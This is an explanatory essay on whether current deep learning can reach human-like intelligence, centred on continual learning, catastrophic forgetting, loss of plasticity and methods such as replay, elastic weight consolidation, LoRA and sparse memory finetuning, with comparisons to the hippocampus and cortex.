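# Is deep learning on a path to human-like intelligence? Continual learning, sample efficiency and the comparison with the brain

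## What is the dispute, and what counts as deep learning in its current form?

Deep learning is a method of building software in which engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing the rules for a task themselves. The network is a large web of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the network's outputs fit the examples. This method produced the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that by 2025 the best of these models scored well enough for gold medals at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics.

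The developer of such a model trains it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, then releases it with what it has learned fixed. People learn from far less and keep learning throughout their lives. Since mid-2025, researchers, executives and commentators have argued over whether these differences will keep deep learning short of human-like intelligence, or whether engineers will close them or can safely ignore them.

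### How developers build a model

Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of them, and their meaning isn't apparent from reading them. *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples.

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. It processes and produces text as tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than a word. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers. In each layer, an operation called attention identifies which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one and blends in information from them. A second operation then reworks each list separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability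 of coming next. Software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the text is complete.

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, and its error over a passage of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 on this scale, and a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39. Gradient descent then computes, for each weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight the other way: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, with η a small step size. The training software repeats this over trillions of tokens, the figure that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the podcaster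 Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026). Part of the attraction is that nobody has to think hard about which text to include. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described the data to Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), as "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

A pretrained model continues text, which does not yet make it a useful assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. The reward sometimes comes from a check that a computer can run, as in mathematics and code, and sometimes from human ratings of the model's answers. On Sutskever's account, the usual procedure is crude. The model takes perhaps thousands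 of steps of thought or action to produce a solution, a grader scores it, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing from an attempt until it has produced a solution.

The developer then stops training the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, points out that users' praise and corrections after release don't change the model's weights. Mathematically, gradient descent could continue indefinitely. But malicious users could teach a model that updated itself on every conversation to be racist, and new training tends to damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Chan (2025) also notes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model.

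In a November 2026 preprint, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights. They call the boundary between training and use "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and nobody appears to have replicated the result yet.

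"Deep learning in its current form" means a transformer that is pretrained, fine-tuned, trained with reinforcement learning and then used with fixed weights. Deep learning is broader than this recipe, and some of the recipe's harshest critics want to replace it with another kind of neural network.

### Learning without changing the weights

A released model can still learn from its context window, the text it can take into account at once, including the user's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Suppose the text lists the floor areas and prices of a dozen houses and ends with a thirteenth area. Amodei recalls early models filling in a plausible price, in effect fitting a line through new data. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model gets better at a task from examples or experience in the window, with no change to its weights. The weights give the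 model a general ability to spot and continue patterns, which it applies to the particular pattern in the window.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in-context learning in 2020. Developers have been lengthening the context window ever since, and several now offer one to two million tokens. Amodei thinks a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and he compares in-context learning to a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job.

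When the session ends, the window empties. Products that seem to remember their users keep notes in a separate database and paste the relevant ones into later windows. For long jobs, developers use compaction, which replaces a full window with a shorter summary so that the work can continue. Both methods preserve only the information that a person or program included in the notes or summary.

### Two meanings of "human-like"

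Much of the dispute comes from two uses of the word "human-like". A system might be human-like because it can do what people can do, or because it learns as people learn, steadily and from modest experience. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* uses a definition of the first kind, which requires artificial general intelligence (AGI) to manage "a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones", such as planning and judging one's own work.

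A model could know every profession on the day of its release and never learn anything more. Sutskever imagines the reverse, a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows rather little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He says a human being would not qualify as an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack most of the world's knowledge and rely on continual learning, which means gaining new knowledge and skills from a stream of experience while keeping the old ones.

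People rarely distinguish between the meanings in public debate. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts.

Marcus had helped to write one such definition himself. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities, worth 10 points each, comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, described as the capability to continually learn new information. The sample questions for it include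 whether the system can summarise the end of the novel draft it saw yesterday, or format a balance sheet to the standard that the team discussed this week.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
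| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these scores don't describe its current ones. But over those two years, the total score doubled while the storage score stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lack of storage "amnesia". They call the use of very long context windows to make up for it a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another.

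The total score is less trustworthy than the profile of separate scores. A model with no memory storage but full marks everywhere else would score 90, though the authors warn that it would be functionally impaired. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anything unable to retain new information across sessions should count as generally intelligent. To keep strengths from cancelling weaknesses, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores the same results with geometric means, which multiply the parts together instead of adding them. GPT-5's working memory score then falls from 43.8 out of 100 to 1.9, because one component, memory for sounds, is zero.

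A system with good enough notes could answer the storage score's question about yesterday's draft without changing any of its weights. The questions test for human-like results, but the talk of contortions suggests that how the system gets them also matters.

### Patel's case, and the replies

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) did most to set off the current round of the dispute. Patel had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit the models perfectly, but he rated the results five out of ten. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the score. A new human editor may also start at five but gets better by noticing what the audience likes and thinking about failures, so Patel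 kept hiring people.

He compares a user to a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. No one would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were.

Patel grants that models improve within a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions become good about four paragraphs in, after he has rewritten its bad drafts, but it loses that understanding when the session ends. Compaction, which condenses the session into a summary, did not solve the problem for him. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary omitted the reason for it. He does not think reinforcement learning fills the gap either, since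 somebody would have to build a practice environment for each small part of an editor's job.

Some of this is Patel's own experience with the tools of early 2025, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suspects that much of it was due to how Patel used them. He asks why Patel doesn't start every session with a file of his own prose, if a few paragraphs of it are enough to make the model useful. He adds that employers spend years training staff but have put far less effort into any single AI tool.

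Sutskever's complaint is about something more fundamental than memory. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn from one set of problems carries over poorly to others. He compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours.

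People at Anthropic are less worried. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution before long. Both sides have a commercial interest in their position, since Anthropic sells models built with the current approach and Sutskever runs a company betting on a different one. Neither side has published the method it has in mind.

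### The sceptical argument in four premises

Put together from these sources, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. People learn continually and from little data.
2. Current models do not.
3. Human-level work requires learning of this kind.
4. More scale (larger models, more data, more computing power) will not supply it.

If all four premises are true, the current recipe will not produce a worker as capable as a person, however much money its developers spend. Without the premise about work, the conclusion is only that models do not learn as people do, which many optimists would accept. Each premise could turn out to be false for a different reason.

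Whether people learn from little data depends on what counts as data. Amodei observes that a language model starts close to a blank slate, while a brain starts with much of its wiring in place, so he puts pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people a head start in vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. But he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. To refute the claim that people learn from less data, someone would have to show that inheritance gives them a large head start even in subjects like algebra, or that a child takes in about as much data as a language model once everything the child sees and hears is counted.

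A released system would disprove the claim about current models if it got steadily better at a job over weeks of ordinary use, with the kind of feedback an employee gets, and kept both the new skill and its old ones. Improvement within one session would not be enough, since Patel already concedes that this happens. It should not matter whether the system stores the gains in its weights or in a well-kept set of notes, because an employer pays for the improvement either way.

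The sharpest exchange on whether human-level work needs such learning is between Amodei and Patel, over programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but Amodei argues that a model can read the code into its context window and start. Patel replies that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory of the job, which few other occupations have. A model with fixed weights would refute the premise that human-level work needs such learning if it matched an employee with six months on the job in work with few written records, such as editing Patel's videos. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Zvi reprints, thought that in mid-2025 most useful tasks had other bottlenecks. He thought models failed at software projects because they were confused or poor at acting on their own, well before a lack of on-the-job learning could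 hold them back.

The forecasts diverge most on the effects of scale. Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase would transform everything. Amodei says that reinforcement learning now shows the same steady returns to scale as pretraining did, and that longer context windows are an engineering problem. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, goes further and expects continued scaling to yield something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The premise would be false if larger models needed less and less experience to master a new task, and retained what they learned for longer, until they reached human levels with no change of method. Greenblatt's view is compatible with that. He thinks models learn less than people from each attempt and judge their own work less reliably, but he regards both as differences of degree and thinks AI systems are already improving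 on them.

Even a sound version of the premise would not rule out deep learning, because a new method could do what scale cannot. Khoja, a co-author of the AGI definition, and Hiscott expect continual learning to require a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models, but probably not an upheaval in the field. Sutskever takes the existence of people as proof that a better learning principle can be found, though he cautions that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models have roughly a quarter of intelligence. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes to cure it by changing how neural networks are trained.

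## Why do neural networks forget when they learn new things, and why do brains forget less?

Researchers have known since 1989 about the forgetting that Sutton hopes to fix. That year the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1+1 and 7+1. Once the network had mastered these, they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of practice on the twos, the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. The score was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth. Roger Ratcliff soon found the same rapid forgetting in networks of other types and sizes.

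Children do not forget how to add one when they learn to add two, so the result was awkward for anyone who took these networks as models of the mind.

### Two tasks and two weights

A model with only two weights can show why neural networks forget. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, giving y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0.

Task A is to output 1 when the input is (1, 1). Gradient descent raises both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1. Task B is to output 0 when the input is (1, 0). The model currently outputs 0.5, so training lowers the first weight to 0. The second weight doesn't change because its input is 0. With weights of (0, 0.5), the model gets B right, but its output on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

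The model had room for both tasks. With weights of (0, 1) it would answer 1 on A and 0 on B. Training on B alone can never get there, because it never moves the second weight, but switching back and forth between the tasks does:

| Round | Weights after training on A | Weights after training on B | Answer on A at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 |
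| 3 | (0.125, 0.875) | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 |
| 10 | (0.001, 0.999) | (0, 0.999) | 0.999 |

The model forgets because the two tasks share a weight and it trains on them one after the other, not because it lacks capacity. While it trains on task B, the error it is reducing contains no term for task A, so nothing prevents its answer for A from changing.

The size of the damage depends on how much the inputs overlap. If the error is half the squared difference between target and answer, one small training step on B changes the answer on A by

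Δy_A = η · e_B · (x_A · x_B)

where η is the step size, e_B is B's target minus the model's answer, and x_A · x_B is the overlap, found by multiplying the matching inputs and adding up the products. Here the overlap is 1. Had the inputs been (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would have been 0, and learning B would have left A alone.

Overlap also makes networks useful, because practice on one input improves the answers to similar inputs that call for similar answers. McCloskey and Cohen suggested that forgetting comes from the single set of shared weights that lets networks generalise. Even very simple networks can also have what French calls "weight cliffs", places where a small change in the weights badly disrupts earlier learning.

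### Stability against plasticity

Any system that learns has to take in new information without losing what it already knows. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity problem. Changing the step size η is a crude way to adjust the balance, because a tiny step protects old answers only by slowing new learning.

Most early remedies reduced the overlap between the parts of the network that different inputs activated. French's method did this by strengthening the most active units for each input and damping the rest. This significantly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But networks with such sparse coding generalised less well to new examples and became worse at telling inputs apart.

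Rehearsal, now usually called replay, avoids that drawback. The trainer mixes old examples in with the new ones, as in the alternating rounds above, and every version researchers tried reduced forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins found a way to rehearse even when the old examples were gone. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and used these pairs in place of the lost data. They worked less well than the original examples but still prevented much of the forgetting. Developers of language models also mix old material into new training.

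The adding network may have been an unfairly hard case, because it started from random weights. In 1993 Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington first trained networks on a random sample from a highly regular domain, and interference disappeared when the networks later learned more from that domain. The new examples resembled the old ones and needed similar answers, so the shared weights helped. Adults also bring years of structured knowledge to new learning, which could explain part of the human advantage. But language models have had far more pretraining than any network had in 1993, and they still forget. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger ones forget more.

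### When a network can no longer learn

Even if forgetting old tasks didn't matter, a network could still fail at continual learning, because after long training it may lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues made the most thorough case that this happens.

Their main test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They paired up the categories to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th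 they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%.

A second experiment kept all the old data available, so forgetting can't explain the later drop in accuracy. The network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, always with images of every kind seen so far. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, because its earlier learning helped. Its accuracy began to fall after 40 kinds, and at 100 it was 5% less accurate than the network trained from scratch.

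The third used reinforcement learning. A simulated robot shaped like an ant earned rewards for walking forward, and the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard algorithm called PPO, which developers have also used to train language models on human feedback, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing every attempt. Researchers usually stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, so they would rarely see this collapse.

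Dohare and colleagues found three changes in the networks that accompanied the decline. Some units, up to a quarter after 800 tasks in one experiment, stopped responding to any input, and gradient descent can almost never revive such units. The weights kept growing, which tends to slow learning. The remaining units also became more alike, leaving fewer distinct features to build on. These changes don't fully explain the problem, because dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, increased plasticity loss without worsening any of the three measures.

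A new network has small, varied, random weights, and long training wears these advantages away. The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of the original state. It trains the network as usual and also keeps a usefulness score u for every hidden unit:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's current output and w_out stands for the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. Occasionally the algorithm takes the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros keep the new unit from affecting the network's answers at first. They also give it a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates so that training can make it useful. In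 the 100-object experiment, the algorithm replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the object experiment and nearly eliminated it for the ant when combined with L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a fresh network. Its final accuracy was only slightly higher than a fresh network's.

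The paper concludes that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting plasticity needs a random ingredient, but its own results are a little more mixed. L2 regularisation limits the size of weights without adding randomness, yet it was enough to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks on the ImageNet series. It fell short elsewhere, including with one of the other simulated robots. The evidence for keeping weights small looks at least as good as the evidence for injecting noise.

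None of these networks was a language model, and Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not appear when a network learns only a few tasks, as in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested small GPT-type transformers. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell.

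Models with 5 million and 12 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million did not decline until after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. The largest, with 314 million, first became more than 1.5% better at the task but eventually declined too. Larger models declined later, but doubling the weights less than doubled the amount of training before the decline began. Mixing the languages together did not prevent the decline, which suggests that abrupt changes of task are not the cause.

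Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues infer that large language models will also lose plasticity if training goes on long enough. That is a big extrapolation, since the model in the weight-editing experiment described earlier had 27 billion weights, more than 80 times as many as the largest model in their study. The loss might also appear only after more training than any developer would do.

### The claim that forgetting is curable

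In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Nichols reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) that the founders hope such an agent will one day run on 20 watts. They told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is curable, and credited the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

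Dohare and colleagues write in their *Nature* paper that continual backpropagation "in its current form does not tackle the forgetting problem". Its usefulness score reflects only current data, so a unit that was vital to an old task but is unused in the new one becomes a candidate for replacement. They suggest a longer-term score that would also count past usefulness, but leave it to future work.

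A second idea from the same group relates more directly to forgetting. Each weight could have its own step size, learned from experience, instead of one step size for the whole network. Weights that hold lasting knowledge would then barely change, while others could still change freely. In the two-task example, if the first weight had a step size of zero, training on A would lead straight to (0, 1), which already solves B. But the learner would need to have discovered from earlier experience that this weight should not change.

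Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, tested a method of this kind that Sutton had published in 1992. It raises a weight's step size when successive corrections push the weight the same way, and lowers it when they cancel out. They used a linear problem with 20 weights. The correct values of 15 never changed, while every 20 examples one of the other five flipped between +1 and −1. The method learned small step sizes for the 15 and large ones for the five, and did as well as a learner that had the constant weights and their best step sizes from the start. Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, did not distinguish between the two groups.

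That is a good result on a very small problem. The method also has its own setting, and the best value for it shifted by five orders of magnitude when the experimenters changed the scale of the numbers. Degris and colleagues list this among the obstacles to using the method in deep networks. Sutton has still built the idea into his plans. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarizes a talk in which he set out a design for an intelligent agent where every learned weight has its own learned step size. The published evidence so far includes a working remedy for plasticity loss and a promising way of protecting weights in linear models, but neither shows a deep network keeping old skills over a long stream of new ones.

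### Hippocampus and cortex

The best-known explanation of why brains forget less is complementary learning systems theory, proposed by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly in 1995. They started from the same conflict as the two-task example. Learning the general structure of the world should happen in small steps that average over many experiences, while remembering where you left the food this morning requires storing a single event at once. One network with one set of weights does badly when it has to do both, so, on their account, evolution produced two networks.

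The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap very little, which keeps one memory from overwriting another. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, much as an artificial network does. The hippocampus repeatedly reactivates recent memories, partly during sleep, and the neocortex learns a little each time, in between other experiences. In the example, this would mean storing task A on the day it is learned and replaying it in between later practice on B, which leads to (0, 1).

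Computer models show that the arrangement can work. French and, independently, Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset built pairs of networks, one for new learning and one for long-term storage, that passed knowledge back and forth in the form of Robins's artificial examples. Both systems forgot gradually.

The evidence from brains is less direct. In 1953 surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form lasting memories of new facts and events, but he kept many from his earlier life, as we would expect if his cortex had already stored them. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. When later experimenters interrupted the bursts of activity in which this replay occurs, rats did worse at learning where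 to find food.

These findings make it likely that replay helps memory, but they do not show that it does so by giving the cortex interleaved practice, which is the part of the theory that would explain the lack of catastrophic forgetting. Replay also happens in awake rats, where it may have more to do with planning. Molaison got better at tracing shapes in a mirror from one day to the next, though he didn't remember practising, so some skills last without much help from the hippocampus.

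In 2016 Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory. They proposed that replay can favour surprising or rewarding experiences instead of replaying each experience in proportion to how often it occurred. They also accepted that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. McRae and Hetherington's pretrained networks had behaved similarly.

Rats have both a hippocampus and a cortex, yet new learning can seem to erase what they learned before. In one set of experiments that French describes, rats learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They were no faster to learn 40 seconds the second time, as if the 8-second training had wiped it out. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them rapidly. This is close to what a simple neural network would do, so having both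 brain structures cannot be enough to prevent this kind of forgetting in every task.

### How much people forget

New learning interferes with old learning in people too. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had volunteers memorise pairs such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn a new adjective for each nonsense word. The new pairs displaced the old ones, but relatively gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task modelled on this one, it forgot catastrophically.

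People can also experience the more drastic kind of forgetting. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, a study from the mid-1990s, found that learning a second movement task could undo the first under some conditions but left it intact under others. The study attributes the difference to consolidation, a process that makes a new skill more durable. How well people are protected from this forgetting therefore seems to depend on the conditions under which they learn.

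People also forget with time. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory for lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, lost most of the benefit of studying a list within a day and the rest far more slowly. He measured what remained by how much faster he could relearn the list, and some benefit lasted long after he could no longer recite it. Similarly, a network that fails every question on an old task can sometimes recover its performance after brief retraining, so a test score of zero can overstate the loss. Later work found that not all forgetting in networks is so easily reversed.

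In an article for Transformer, the writer says they passed calculus 12 years ago and expect to fail a test on it today. By that standard, a model could forget some of what it learned and still match people. It would need to lose old skills slowly enough to keep using them, and to relearn neglected ones with less practice than they took the first time.

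## Can a language model keep learning in its weights after release?

Developers currently keep language models up to date by replacing them. They collect new data, train a new version centrally, test it and release the same weights to everyone. They often fine-tune an existing model instead of starting again, because pretraining has become prohibitively expensive, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting in Language Models*.

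Giving every user a personal copy of the model, trained a little each night on that user's work, would come closer to how people learn, but it would be expensive. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. One copy can answer many users at once because the hardware loads each weight and applies it to a whole batch of conversations. With separate copies, the provider would have to load a different set of weights for each user and also pay for each copy's training.

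The provider would also find it hard to guarantee how each copy behaves. Marek and colleagues note that forgetting can extend to a model's safety and alignment behaviour. Test results for one set of weights may not hold after an update, and a million users would mean a million sets to test. Two colleagues could ask the same question and get different answers for reasons neither can see. An engineer investigating a fault would need the affected user's weights from the day it occurred.

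Most research on continual learning deals with the loss of old abilities. Preventing that loss would not remove the other drawbacks of updating a model's weights after release, but until someone prevents it, there is little reason to accept them.

### Protecting what the model already knows

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation, which discourages training from changing the weights that old tasks rely on. It minimises

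loss = L_new + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of training on the old task. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which the method estimates from how much small changes in the weight affect the model's predictions on the old task. λ controls how much the old task counts overall. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights.

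In the earlier example with two weights, training on task A ended at (0.5, 0.5), and training on B then lowered the answer on A from 1 to 0.5. Both weights have an importance of 1, because the answer on A responds equally to both. With λ = 1, training on B stops at (0.25, 0.5). The answer on A falls only to 0.75, but the answer on B is 0.25 instead of 0.

The method has settled on a compromise between the two tasks, although weights of (0, 1) would solve both. It misses this solution because it rates each weight separately, so it can't account for the fact that lowering one weight does no harm if the other rises by the same amount. A table of how every pair of weights interacts would capture this, but for a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their method on small networks that learned to classify images of digits and to play Atari games.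 Researchers now use the method mostly as a point of comparison for newer ones.

Replay protects the model's answers directly and leaves the weights free to move. The version that worked best for Marek and colleagues adds a penalty whenever the model's predictions on old text drift from what they were before the new training. They measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p_old · log(p_old / p_new)

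where the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If the original model gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51.

The original training text is often enormous, secret or lost. But a language model can generate similar text, which Marek and colleagues used instead. They first tested this on a tiny model of 2 million weights that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, the model's accuracy on the old tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. When they mixed examples of the old tasks, generated by a frozen copy of the model, into the training data, the forgetting disappeared.

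They then taught mathematical text to a model with 205 million weights that had been trained on general web pages. The model forgot less with replay and the KL penalty than with any of the other methods they tried, whether the old text was real or self-generated. They last tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an assistant with about a billion weights that Meta released without its training data. When given only the marker that opens a document, it produced the beginnings of a clinical trial report, an article about Cinderella and a Python program. With such text as replay, the model learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

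Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. A model with 6 million weights that had trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight, could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Commercial developers sometimes train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run, and these models may be the hardest to keep teaching.

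All the models in these experiments except the tiny one changed subject only once. Over longer periods, the amount of old material to replay keeps growing, so Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't need replay (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2025).

### Restricting where the changes happen

The usual way to limit changes is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them, called an adapter. Suppose a layer's weights form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces W with W + B·A, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because adapters are so small, a provider could store one for each user, and could always remove it to get the original model back.

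But while the adapter is in use, it affects the model's response to every input, so old abilities can still suffer. The evidence on how much they suffer is mixed. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning both in earlier work cited by Lin and colleagues and in the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, but it forgot less in the first and more in the second.

Lin and colleagues made the changes more selective. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaces one of the ordinary layers. The memory layer is a table of a million slots, and each token draws on only a tiny fraction of them. Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and training every slot that a new fact happens to use still caused forgetting. The researchers therefore scored each slot i by how specific it was to the new material:

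score = (share of the new material's lookups that go to slot i) × log((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

Here N is the number of batches in a reference sample of ordinary text (1,000), and nᵢ is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that receives 1% of the lookups scores 0.046 if nine of the reference batches used it, and zero if all of them did. Search engines use the same formula to find the words that best distinguish a document.

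The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and each step of training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. Full fine-tuning on the same facts lowered this score by 89% and LoRA by 71%, and neither learned the new facts better than the memory method did. Each method used the training algorithm that suited it best, but the memory method also forgot less when all three used the same one.

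This model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that have already finished pretraining and again reports minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged the models' school-level mathematics. Both studies taught the models answers to factual questions. A few memory slots can hold a fact, but neither study tested whether they can hold a skill such as editing a podcast.

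Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) also varies how often different weights change. In an ordinary transformer, the attention mechanism adapts to every new token, while the weights never change after release. *Nested Learning* describes a model called Hope, which adds a chain of blocks that update their own weights as the model reads, each at a different rate between those two extremes. The less often a block updates, the more slowly it adapts, but the longer it keeps what it has learned.

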